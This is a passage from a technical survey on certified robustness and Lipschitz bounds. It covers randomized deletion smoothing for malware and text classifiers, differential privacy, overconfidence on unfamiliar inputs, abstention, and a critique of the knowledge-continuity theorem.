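Randomized smoothing avoids having to find a Lipschitz constant for each layer, but its usual random noise does not suit strings, because adding 0.3 to a letter or a byte makes no sense. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes elements instead. It makes many copies of a string, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, runs the classifier on what remains, and returns the most common label.

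Deletion protects against all three kinds of edit. Suppose an attacker substitutes r bytes in a file. With probability p^r, the random deletions remove all r of them, and what remains has the same distribution as if the attacker had done nothing. If the original file's label wins with probability μ, its probability on the altered file is therefore at least

μ − (1 − p^r).

The same bound holds for insertions, which random deletion may remove, and for deletions, which it might have made anyway. With two classes, the label stays the same while this is at least 1/2, which gives a certified radius of

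r = ln(3/2 − μ) / ln p, rounded down.

If p is 0.995 and all the votes agree, the radius is 138 edits. If μ is 0.9, it is 101.

This is also a Lipschitz result under edit distance, because one edit to the string changes the probability of a label by at most 1 − p. For p = 0.995, the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.005 for any base classifier, even a transformer with no useful constant of its own. As with images, the certificate is probabilistic because it relies on sampling.

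### Malware

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection. An attacker can often get malware classified as benign, without changing what it does, by adding bytes that never run or rewriting instructions in an equivalent way. Hamming distance is a poor measure of these changes because one inserted byte shifts all the later ones. Edit distance counts the insertion as one change, and for attacks that make many small edits, it also roughly tracks the attacker's effort.

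The detector was MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program's raw bytes. Huang and colleagues trained it on files with random deletions, since smoothing usually works poorly with ordinary training. The table gives results for Sleipnir2, a dataset of Windows programs. The last column is the radius the formula gives if all the votes agree.

| Deletion probability | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
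|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is almost equal to the largest possible radius at every deletion rate, so the votes must be nearly unanimous for at least half the files. The main limit on the radius is therefore how much of a file can be deleted before the detector stops working well. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector receives only about one byte in 200 and still classifies 96.5% of the files correctly. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes is 91%. The method runs the classifier thousands of times per file, but checking every possible file within 128 edits would take more than 10^308 runs.

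Accuracy drops more on VTFeed, a dataset that Lucas and colleagues collected from a commercial malware service. It falls from 98.9% to 92.1% for a median radius of 22 bytes, and to 86.9% for a median radius of 68 bytes.

A radius of 137 bytes is useful against some attacks. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could evade most of those rules with fewer than 128 edits. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of a typical file in the dataset, and some attacks make millions of edits. Four of the six published attacks that Huang and colleagues tried went well beyond the certified radius. The smoothed detector was still harder to fool in four of the six cases, and it reduced the success rate of one attack with no known defence by 20 percentage points. These improvements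 are empirical, so a better attack could reverse them.

The certificate also covers files whose true label has changed. Huang and colleagues consider this harmless, because overestimating what an attacker can do only makes the guarantee stronger than necessary. That is reasonable for malicious files. If a few edits break a piece of malware, the detector will keep calling it malicious, but this false alarm does little harm. The argument is less reasonable for benign files. If someone writes 100 bytes of malicious code into a benign program with a certified radius of 137 bytes, the certificate guarantees that the detector will still call the program benign.

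They reduced this problem by lowering the share of votes needed to call a file malicious, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy. By the formula, a radius of 582 bytes corresponds to a threshold of about 5% of the votes. A benign file then needs about 95%, so its radius cannot exceed about 11 bytes.

### Random deletion for ordinary text

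Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran RS-Del on the classifiers they had built for LipsLev, with a deletion probability of 90%. On AG-News, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 48.2%, and the share of texts certified for one edit fell from 38.8% to 4.6%. On SST-2, that share rose from 14.6% to 22.4%. RS-Del took one to two seconds per text. Huang and colleagues recommend training the classifier on texts with deletions, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues had not done, so the comparison probably underrates RS-Del.

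Two later methods adapt it to language. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes whole tokens instead of characters and extends the certificate to more than two classes. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the deletion rate to the input because texts vary in length. Deleting 90% of a 500-word review leaves about 50 words, which may be enough to judge it, but deleting 90% of a ten-word sentence leaves one. The paper also extends the proof to cover variable deletion rates.

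They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude compared with the best earlier methods. For a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about five more edits in the radius. There are five million ways to replace a single token in such a text, so each additional edit multiplies the number of texts covered by roughly a million. Five more edits is still a real improvement for a short text.

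### Differential privacy

Databases are discrete too, and differential privacy applies a Lipschitz condition to them. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. It lets an organisation publish statistics about a group of people while revealing very little about any one of them. The organisation adds random noise to its answers, so each database produces a range of possible outputs with different probabilities.

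Let D and D' be two databases that differ in one person's record. A mechanism M, meaning the procedure that produces the published output, is ε-differentially private if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D') is in S)

for every set S of possible outputs and every such pair of databases. Someone who sees the output can then learn very little about whether the true database was D or D'. With ε = 0.1, no output is more than about 1.105 times as likely under one as under the other.

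Changing k records one at a time multiplies the probability by at most e^ε at each step, and so by at most e^(k·ε) overall. After taking logarithms, this becomes

|ln P(M(D) is in S) − ln P(M(D') is in S)| ≤ ε · (number of records that differ).

This is the Lipschitz condition with constant ε. The input distance is the Hamming distance between databases, and the output distance is the largest difference in log-probability.

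A second Lipschitz constant determines how much noise to add. When a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have diabetes, changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so the count's Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) with scale 1/ε makes the published count ε-differentially private. For ε = 0.1, the noise typically changes the count by around 10, which matters little if the count is 5,000.

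The metric is not in dispute here, because the guarantee is about individual people and the distance counts people. Designers still have to check that the two match. If one patient has 20 records, a guarantee for one record is too weak, and the distance should count patients instead. This mistake has an obvious correction, unlike a disagreement over how far apart two sentences are.

A Lipschitz bound on parity was useless for a classifier, because every one-bit change alters the correct answer, but such a bound is useful for privacy. Suppose the hospital wants to publish whether its number of diabetic patients is odd or even. Anyone who knows the diagnosis of every patient but one could work out the last one from the answer. Differential privacy prevents this by limiting how accurate the published answer can be. With ε = 0.1, no mechanism can guarantee being right more than about 52.5% of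 the time on every database.

### Programs and string transducers

Programmers have a similar reason to want outputs that change gradually, since sensors make small errors and computers round numbers. *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs* (Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi, 2012) traces the idea to Chaudhuri and colleagues, who first defined a robust program as one that computes a continuous function and later adopted the stronger condition that the function is Lipschitz.

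A program can be Lipschitz even if its internal steps are abrupt. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a road network by repeatedly choosing the nearest unvisited place. A tiny change in one road's length can alter the order of these choices and the final route. But the length of the shortest route changes by at most the total change in road lengths, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1 when that total is used as the distance between inputs. Similarly, a classifier's scores can be Lipschitz when its label is not.

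Samanta, Deshmukh and Chaudhuri extended the condition to string transducers, simple machines that read one string and write another. They gave procedures for checking whether a transducer's output changes in proportion to its input, using generalised versions of Hamming and edit distance. For example, a transducer that writes every letter twice has a Lipschitz constant of 2 under edit distance, because each edit to the input causes at most two in the output. A transducer that inverts all the later bits if the first bit is 1 has no constant that works for every length, because changing the first bit can change the whole output.

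### Adding a fixed slack

The Lipschitz condition is too strict for many programs that run on real computers. Gazeau and colleagues consider a program that divides its input by 16 and stores numbers in steps of 2^−32, always rounding down. The exact function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/16. The inputs 1 and 1 − 2^−32 are one step apart, and their outputs are still one step apart after rounding. The program's constant is therefore 1, which is 16 times larger, although its rounding error is negligible.

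Their solution is to add a fixed amount to the bound:

d(f(x), f(x')) ≤ k · d(x, x') + ε

for all inputs x and x' within some distance δ of each other. Here ε is an amount of permitted error and has nothing to do with privacy. With k = 1/16 and ε = 2^−32, the division program satisfies the condition. Slack also covers programs that search for an answer in steps of a chosen size and stop when they are close enough. Their output jumps by a whole step at a time, so they are not Lipschitz for any constant, but a slack of one step is enough.

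Proving a Lipschitz-type guarantee for a loop is difficult because a small change in the input can alter how many times the loop runs. Gazeau and colleagues analyze the loop as a whole, separating the variables that decide when it stops from those that hold the result. They applied this method to Dijkstra's algorithm and to CORDIC, which pocket calculators use to compute cosines. They had to do part of the CORDIC proof by hand, and they do not claim that it would be easy to automate.

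Slack could be useful for text as well. Suppose that k edits can change a classifier's margin by up to 0.4 + 0.01·k, where 0.4 is the slack. One edit can change the margin by up to 0.41, so the Lipschitz constant may be as high as 0.41. For a text with a margin of 1, that constant certifies only two edits, while the bound with slack certifies 59. However, the slack has to be smaller than the margin, or the bound certifies no edits at all.

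### What these cases have in common

In all these cases, people could choose a distance without first deciding which inputs mean the same thing, because attackers have to make edits, privacy guarantees protect individuals, and engineers know roughly how large a rounding error can be. Language tasks often lack such a starting point, so some researchers certify robustness only to synonym replacements, as *RS-Del* (Huang et al.) notes.

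The functions also resemble majority more than parity. LipsLev adds up contributions from the whole text, TF-IDF divides each word's count by the document's length, and the malware detector has to reach the same answer from different small samples of a file. Their Lipschitz constants are small because no single element has much influence. This also makes them unsuitable for tasks where one element should decide the answer.

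This helps explain why LipsLev did so much better on Fake-News than on SST-2. A news article contains many clues to its origin, while a sentence from a film review may have only one word that expresses an opinion. Length also matters within datasets. The SST-2 sentences that LipsLev certified for one edit averaged 127 characters, compared with 98 for the rest, and the exhaustive check showed the same tendency. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single edit changes the meaning of a long text less than that of a short one.

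On SST-2, the exhaustive check found that about 35% of the classifier's correct predictions could be overturned by a single-character edit. Most such edits are typos that a reader would ignore. But changing "now funny" to "not funny" also takes one edit, and the check would count it as a failure if the classifier correctly changed its prediction.

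## What should a model do with noise or an identifier string that has no correct label?

Most strings that a sentiment classifier could receive, unlike "now funny" and "not funny", have no correct sentiment. Sun and colleagues base their second objection to Lipschitz continuity on inputs with no correct label. Their examples are a UUID (a kind of identifier) given to a sentiment classifier and an image of Gaussian noise (pixel values drawn at random from a bell curve) that a model must classify as a dog or a cat. A Lipschitz bound limits how much a model's scores can change around these inputs as strictly as around real sentences and photographs, although no label would be right. This is a serious problem if obeying the bound on meaningless inputs makes a model worse on meaningful ones.

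### Three questions about one UUID

A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a 128-bit number that programs use to name things such as records and files. People write it as 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens, for example 3f2b8c1e-97d4-4a60-b5e2-6c0f1d8a7b93. The effect of a small Lipschitz constant on a model that reads this string depends on the question the model is asked.

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given the UUID, and its score, the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", changes by at most 0.1 per character edit. If the UUID scores 0.8, the classifier labels it positive and provably does the same for every string within seven edits. This guarantee is correct but worthless, because the UUID has no correct sentiment label. It also doesn't harm the classification of real sentences. For example, "I love this film" has 16 characters and the UUID has 36,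 so they are at least 20 edits apart. Over 20 edits the score can change by 2, which is its whole range from −1 to 1, so the UUID's score doesn't limit the sentence's score.

If the task is to identify the UUID's version, the first digit of the third group gives the answer. Here it is 4, which means that a program chose nearly all the other digits at random. Changing it to 7 makes the string a version 7 UUID, which begins with a timestamp. A classifier that labels both strings correctly cannot have a certified radius of one character at either, so a Lipschitz constant small enough to certify one edit would force an error. A weighted Hamming distance with a high weight on the version digit would suit this task much better, because the other digits don't affect the answer.

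The last question is which record the UUID points to. Suppose a hospital gives every patient record a random version 4 UUID. Each UUID has a correct record, but similar UUIDs do not belong to similar patients, so knowing a thousand of the answers does not help predict the next. A small Lipschitz constant cannot help a model learn this, but it is easy to achieve because random UUIDs are so far apart. Among a million of them, the closest two typically differ in about 15 of the 32 digits, so a program that returned the record with the closest UUID would tolerate at least six wrong digits. It probably should not, because a UUID with one wrong digit almost certainly belongs to no record, and an ordinary database would report that instead of opening a patient's file.

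### Unlabelled inputs need not raise the constant

The version number requires a large Lipschitz constant because two nearby strings have different correct labels. Inputs without labels cannot cause this conflict, and a simple construction can assign them outputs without increasing the constant.

Let A be a set of cat pictures and B a set of dog pictures, and let d(x, A) be the distance from an input x to the nearest picture in A. Suppose every picture in A is at least 2r away from every picture in B. Define

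F(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / 2,

and label x "cat" if F(x) is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

By the triangle inequality, moving from x to x' changes the distance to any given picture by at most d(x, x'). The distances to the nearest cat picture and the nearest dog picture therefore each change by at most d(x, x'). The difference between them changes by at most 2d(x, x'), and F is half that difference, so F changes by at most d(x, x'). F therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 over all possible inputs, including noise.

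For a picture in A, d(x, A) is 0 and d(x, B) is at least 2r, so F(x) is at least r. For a picture in B, F(x) is at most −r. So every labelled picture gets the right label and keeps it under any change smaller than r. If a cat picture and a dog picture are exactly 2r apart, no classifier can keep both labels right under larger changes, because the picture halfway between them is only r from each.

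The proof uses only the properties of a metric, so it also works for strings and edit distance. Edward McShane published a more general theorem in 1934. If a function that outputs one number has Lipschitz constant L on some of the points in a metric space, it can always be extended to the rest with the same L. In the earlier example with three tokens, the steep stretch between "fine" and "bad" was a fault of that particular network, and another network could have matched its scores on all three tokens without that stretch.

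In principle, then, Sun and colleagues' unlabelled inputs do not make a Lipschitz bound any harder to satisfy. But F still labels noise. Suppose inputs are single numbers, with one cat at 0 and one dog at 4. Then F(0) is 2, and F(−1000) is (1004 − 1000)/2, which is also 2, so the classifier calls −1000 a cat with the same score as the real cat. No input can score higher for "cat" than the nearest labelled cat, but a distant input can score just as high, so a high score is not evidence that the input resembles a cat.

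### Why such a function is hard to learn

F is easy to write down, but using it requires the sets A and B. If they contain only the training pictures, F gives every new picture the label of the training picture closest to it in pixel distance, which is correct only when both show the same animal. If they contain every possible picture of a cat or a dog, computing F requires having already solved the task.

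Ordinary training isn't designed to find F either. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, used standard software to fit a linear classifier to five numbers. The training labels were 0 for the inputs 0, 0.3 and 0.4, and 1 for the inputs 0.7 and 1. The classifier labelled all five correctly, but it switched labels at about 0.6946, so its prediction for 0.7 was stable only within 0.0054. F would have switched at 0.55 and certified a radius of 0.15 for all five inputs, nearly 28 times as large as 0.0054.

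In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), Béthune, Novello and colleagues trained networks to learn a related function, the signed distance from an input to the edge of the region that the data occupy. This distance is positive inside the region and negative outside, so a model that computed it could recognise unfamiliar inputs without having been trained on any.

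Their method trains a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to separate the data from artificial counterexamples, which start as random images. Training alternates with a step that uses the network's gradients to move the counterexamples towards the edge of the data, where they are harder to separate. They prove that if the counterexamples fill the rest of the input space except for a narrow gap around the data, the best possible function for the training objective is the signed distance plus a small constant. Because the Lipschitz constant is 1, an attacker who moves an input by ε can change the score by at most ε.

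They trained on one class at a time and tested whether the network gave new members of that class higher scores than members of the other classes. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%. On MNIST digits the average AUROC was 95.5%, and it was guaranteed to stay at or above 78.4% under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.14. On CIFAR-10 the average was 57.4%, below the 64.8% of two methods that offer no guarantee, and the guaranteed figure of 38.4% was worse than guessing. When they trained on larger photographs of cats and used dogs as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC was just over 55%.

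Here a suitable function provably exists, but training on realistic photographs did not produce a useful classifier. The test was, however, harder than telling cats from dogs with labelled examples of both. Noise should also be much easier to recognise than a dog, because it is further from any photograph in pixel distance. Béthune and colleagues suspect that the ℓ2 distance itself caused the failure. If they are right, even a network that had learned the signed distance perfectly might have done badly, because a new dog may be as close to the training cats as a new cat is. The number of parameters a smooth fit may require is a separate obstacle.

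### Which inputs should count?

One response to the objection is to exclude meaningless inputs from the guarantee. Izza and Marques-Silva distinguish three ways of deciding which inputs it covers, shown here for a sentiment classifier.

| Inputs | What counts | What a guarantee can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | every string | certainty for every string |
| Constrained | every string that passes an explicit rule, such as a filter that rejects UUIDs | certainty, provided the software enforces the rule |
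| Distribution-restricted | strings that are likely to occur among film reviews | a high probability, provided the estimated distribution is right |

For unconstrained inputs, they prove that no classifier with at least two labels is robust everywhere, however small the radius. The label has to switch abruptly somewhere between a "cat" image and a "dog" image, which is also why labels cannot be Lipschitz. The proof's conclusion also holds for strings with a radius of one character, because single-character edits can turn any string into any other. They conclude that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile".

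That conclusion is too strong. A certificate for one photograph concerns only that photograph, so it stays true even if the classifier is fragile elsewhere. The function F also switches labels, but never within r of a labelled picture. Unlabelled inputs even help, since they give a classifier room to switch labels where no one needs a stable answer. The argument does count against claiming robustness for all inputs after checking only a sample.

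Explicit rules can solve the problem for some inputs. UUIDs have a regular format, so a simple filter can catch them before they reach a sentiment classifier. Rules can also exclude the neighbours that the impossibility proof relies on. For example, if a program accepts only valid ISBNs, it will reject any input an attacker makes by changing one digit of a valid ISBN. But nobody has a simple rule that separates all noise from all photographs.

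Relying on the data distribution is more flexible but less safe. Izza and Marques-Silva point out that people have to estimate the distribution from a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, and that an improbable input is still possible. Attackers add to the risk because they can choose improbable inputs. Spammers have long padded their messages with random characters to get past filters. A spam message with a UUID at the end is still spam, so it has a correct label even though the UUID alone has none.

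Adversarial examples are improbable: random noise hardly ever produced one in Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. A robustness measure that excludes improbable inputs can therefore miss the adversarial examples that made people want a guarantee. This is the best reason to prefer a bound that holds for every input, even if it also covers many strings that no one will ever send.

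### Confidence far from the data

Some meaningless inputs will get past any filter. The model can then return its highest-scoring label, return a label with low confidence, or abstain. Confidence is the probability the model gives its chosen label.

Returning the highest score is risky because ordinary networks are often very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLUs and linear layers. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because of this structure, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. Each score then changes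 at a constant rate, and the lead of the class with the highest rate keeps growing, so its probability approaches 1. This requires only that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in that region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

A small Lipschitz constant slows this process but does not stop it. With two classes and a score lead that grows by only 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 62% after one unit, 92% after five and 99.995% after 20. In a radial basis function network, which compares the input with stored examples, every score instead approaches zero as the input moves away from the training data, so all classes end up about equally likely.

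The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a limited range, but the problem still occurs. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about eight. After they clipped the values to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

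One remedy adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on them. A second also searches within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 of each noise image for the point where the network is most confident, and trains on that point. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst case near noise |
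|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other things (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Neither remedy made the networks less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so a network can learn to be unsure about noise with almost no loss of accuracy. Photographs of unfamiliar things are harder, and training on noise did not help with them. Training on noise alone also left the networks open to attack, because small changes to the noise brought their confidence back up to 98.5%.

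### Certified low confidence

The 11.2% in the table is empirical, so a better search might find noise images that the model classifies with higher confidence. Systems that screen their inputs can also be attacked. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed that small changes to an input could easily fool the leading methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the training data.

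Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, replaced the search with a proof. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on how far any class's score can lead any other within a given distance of the input. If no lead can exceed u and there are ten classes, no class can have a probability above

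1 / (1 + 9·e^(−u)).

GOOD trains the network to keep this limit low around unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the result with a photograph of a chimpanzee, which was not among the training images and belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary network was overconfident about it. A network trained with GOOD is provably less than 22.7% confident in any class for every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 of the photograph. By the formula, its lead is at most 0.97 for those images.

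A Lipschitz constant can provide the same kind of guarantee. If the largest lead at the chimpanzee photograph is g, and the scores have Lipschitz constant L under ℓ∞, no lead within distance r of the photograph can exceed g + 2·L·r. This considerably weakens Sun and colleagues' objection. None of the ten classes is correct for the photograph, but low confidence is still the correct response, and a bound can prove that no small change will produce high confidence.

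Training such a network requires unfamiliar images. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 50 million small pictures from the internet and removed the known CIFAR images, but many of the remaining pictures showed cats, dogs and other CIFAR-10 subjects. Requiring guaranteed low confidence on all of them would also have lowered the network's confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. The researchers therefore enforced the worst-case limit only on the images where it was easiest to meet, which was 80% of them for the network in the chimpanzee example. On the rest, the network only had to be unsure about the unaltered image.

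The paper that introduced GOOD reports almost no loss of accuracy. But *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) notes that interval bounds become loose in deep networks, so GOOD needs shallow ones, whose accuracy of about 91% on CIFAR-10 was far below the best at the time. Both statements can be true if most of the gap comes from the shallow design rather than the training.

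Their successor, ProoD, separates the two jobs. A small certified network estimates the probability q that the input is familiar, while an ordinary network of any design gives each class a probability p on the assumption that it is. With K classes, the final probability of a class is

q·p + (1 − q)/K.

Since p is at most 1, the confidence cannot exceed 1/K + q·(K − 1)/K, whatever the ordinary network outputs. If q is provably at most 0.05 around some image and there are ten classes, the confidence there is at most 14.5%. Meinke and colleagues also restrict the signs of some weights in the small network, which provably prevents confidence from growing without limit far from the data.

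ProoD's guarantee covers only unfamiliar images, so an attacker can still alter a photograph of a dog until the model calls it a cat or treats it as unfamiliar. Meinke and colleagues accept this because defending familiar images usually lowers accuracy. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) certifies detection against ℓ2-bounded changes for any network without extra training, and also reports high certified robustness on familiar images.

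### Abstention

A program that reads only a model's label will act on it even when the model's confidence is 11%. If the model abstains instead, its uncertainty is explicit, and the system can ask a person or switch to a safe mode.

Abstention also avoids the harmful part of Izza and Marques-Silva's impossibility result. Suppose the classifier based on F abstains whenever F(x) lies strictly between −s and s, for some s no larger than r. Any input it labels "cat" then scores at least s, and any input it labels "dog" scores at most −s. Since F has a Lipschitz constant of 1, these inputs are at least 2s apart, so no change smaller than 2s can turn one label into the other, even for noise. In the example with a cat at 0 and a dog at 4, r is 2. If s is 0.5, the classifier abstains between 1.5 and 2.5, and every "cat" is at least 1 away from every "dog". A larger s would widen that gap, but smaller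 changes to a labelled input would then make the classifier abstain.

This rule does not catch the input −1000, whose score is as high as the cat's. To catch it, the model must also abstain when the nearest labelled example is too far away. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies a rule that returns the label of the nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". The rule measures distance in a network's representation space, the space of its internal activations.

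Balcan and colleagues assume the network is far from Lipschitz. A tiny change to the input can move its representation any distance, but only along a line whose direction is random. The attacker sees the line and picks the worst point on it. Strategic behaviour can produce a similar situation. They imagine a public rating of employers based partly on the ratio of managers to other staff. A company can change this ratio as much as it likes by renaming jobs, but may have no control over the other things the rating measures.

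If a model can't abstain, an attacker has a good chance of success however well separated the classes are. In a large enough ball around the data, at least one class occupies no more than half the volume. From a typical example of that class, moving in a random direction leads to another label with probability almost 1/2. Redrawing the boundaries to protect that class exposes another one.

With abstention, reaching a region far from the data is no longer enough, and the attacker has to land within τ of a training example with the wrong label. Such targets are tiny in a space with many dimensions. If there are m training examples, the nearest one with a wrong label is at distance r, and the space has n dimensions, the attacker succeeds with probability at most

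m · (τ/r)^(n − 1).

For 50,000 examples and τ = r/2, the formula gives about 0.095 in 20 dimensions and less than 10^−25 in 100. In 10 dimensions it gives more than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

If τ is very small, the model is safe but useless, because it also abstains on most ordinary inputs. Balcan and colleagues prove that the model will rarely abstain on ordinary inputs if the data form reasonably tight clusters, though other conditions also suffice. For example, if 100 balls of radius τ/2 cover 99% of the data and each contains at least 0.5% of it, about 1,850 random training examples are enough to keep abstention on ordinary inputs to 1%, with 99% probability. The theory counts every abstention under attack as a success. That is reasonable if a person can take over, but an attacker who only wants to disable a service could do so by making the model abstain.

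The random direction is the most doubtful assumption, since people who attack real networks usually look for the best direction they can find. If the attacker can move the representation any distance in any direction, abstention fails too, because the attacker can move it onto a training example with the wrong label. *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2024) therefore answers "no" for a worst-case attacker. Against such an attacker, a model that can abstain still needs some limit on how far a small change to the input can move its representation.

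## Can robustness be measured on the data instead of on all inputs?

Researchers can leave inputs that have no correct label out of the measurement instead of teaching a model to abstain on them. Knowledge continuity, which Sun and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, does this by averaging over the data distribution. In sentiment classification, a UUID then counts only as often as UUIDs appear among the reviews. Knowledge continuity also replaces the distance between inputs with a distance inside the network, and changes in the output with changes in the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is.

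### Volatility

An input's representation at layer k is the list of activations the network computes for it at that layer. Sun and colleagues require a metric on these representations, such as Euclidean distance, but not on the inputs or outputs. For a transformer, they represent a text by a single vector, which is either the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. They treat texts with the same vector as one point so that the distance is still a metric.

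The k-volatility of an input x with label y is the average of

|loss(x, y) − loss(x', y')| / d_k(x, x')

over examples (x', y') drawn at random from the data distribution. Here d_k(x, x') is the distance between the two representations at layer k. Pairs with the same output count as zero, which avoids dividing by a distance of zero. A model is ε-knowledge continuous at layer k if its average volatility over the data is below ε.

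Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on one review and 0.9 on another. If the reviews are 4 apart at layer 6, the pair contributes 0.8/4 = 0.2. If they are 0.5 apart, it contributes 1.6. An example therefore has low volatility if the examples near it have similar losses, or if there are hardly any examples near it.

Comparing losses instead of outputs gives volatility an advantage over the Lipschitz condition on tasks where changing one word or digit can change the correct label. In sentiment classification, the output should change between "I am happy" and "I am sad". A model that labels both correctly has a low loss on both, so the pair adds little to its volatility. A perfect parity classifier has zero volatility at every layer, although it cannot have a certified radius of even one bit.

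### What the probability bound covers

Sun and colleagues' main theorem turns low volatility into a guarantee. It starts with a set A of reference examples, a radius δ at layer k and a loss change η. Call an example "deviant" if its loss differs from that of a random example by more than η on average. The theorem limits the share of deviant examples among those within δ of A. If distances at the layer have no upper limit and A contains a negligible share of the data, the limit is

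ε·δ/η.

For ε = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and η = 0.4, this gives 0.25, so at most a quarter of the examples near A would be deviant. Halving the volatility or the radius would halve that limit.

However, the theorem is not correct as stated. Suppose the data are 100 equally likely film reviews, half of them positive, and a model mislabels just one, a positive one. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. At layer k, the mislabelled review is 0.4 away from one other positive review, and all other pairs are 10 apart. The average volatility is then below 0.003. If A contains only that other positive review, with δ = 0.5 and η = 0.4, the theorem implies that fewer than 0.4% of the examples near A are deviant. But only two reviews are within 0.5 of A, and one of them is the mislabelled review, so the true figure is 50%.

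The proof relies on Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average. Applied to volatility, it does give a valid result for pairs. If we draw two examples at random, the probability that they get different outputs, lie within δ of each other and have losses more than η apart is at most ε·δ/η. Converting this into a share of the *nearby* examples requires dividing by the probability of being nearby, which may be tiny. Sun and colleagues have a lower limit for that probability, but it holds only if

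δ > B·√(½·ln(2/P(A))),

where B is an upper limit on distances at the layer and P(A) is the share of the data in A. If A contains 10% of the data, δ must exceed 1.22·B, which is further than any two points can be apart. The formula ε·δ/η comes from letting P(A) shrink to zero, which makes the condition even harder to meet.

Their certification algorithm, which they ran on one layer of GPT-2, uses the same formula, so its output has the same problem. With 100 reference examples, the algorithm would need a radius above 1.63·B. The valid result for pairs is much weaker than the theorem. It can hold even for a model that fails on every close pair, because random examples are rarely close together.

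### Links to Lipschitz continuity

The two kinds of continuity are easiest to compare when the "layer" is the input itself. Suppose labels are 0 or 1, outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is |f(x) − y|. If two examples have the same label, the difference in their losses equals the difference in their outputs. Volatility over such pairs is therefore the average slope of f between them, so low volatility implies an average version of the Lipschitz condition. For a deeper layer, the limit on the average slope is ε times the Lipschitz constants of the layers before it, since those constants limit how much the layers can stretch distances.

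This result holds only for pairs with the same label, although Sun and colleagues state it for all pairs. A perfect classifier has zero volatility, but its outputs still change between classes.

In the other direction, suppose f has Lipschitz constant L. Two examples' losses then differ by at most |f(x) − f(x')| + |y − y'|, so the average volatility at the input is at most

L + the average of |y − y'| / d(x, x').

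The second term depends only on the data, and it is small if examples with different labels are rarely close together. A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees low volatility only on data of this kind. For deeper layers, the network must also keep different inputs apart, because squeezing them together would make the distances in the denominator tiny. Sun and colleagues' formula divides by the layers' Lipschitz constants, but these constants limit how much a layer can stretch distances, not how much it can shrink them.

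They also derive a certified radius for vector inputs, meant to hold with a certain probability. The derivation assumes that if the slope is small between most pairs of examples, it is also small between an example and every point around it. The function that climbs from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.5001 shows why this assumption fails. The slope between almost every random pair of points is moderate, but an input at 0.5 is right beside the steep stretch.

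### Experiments on film reviews

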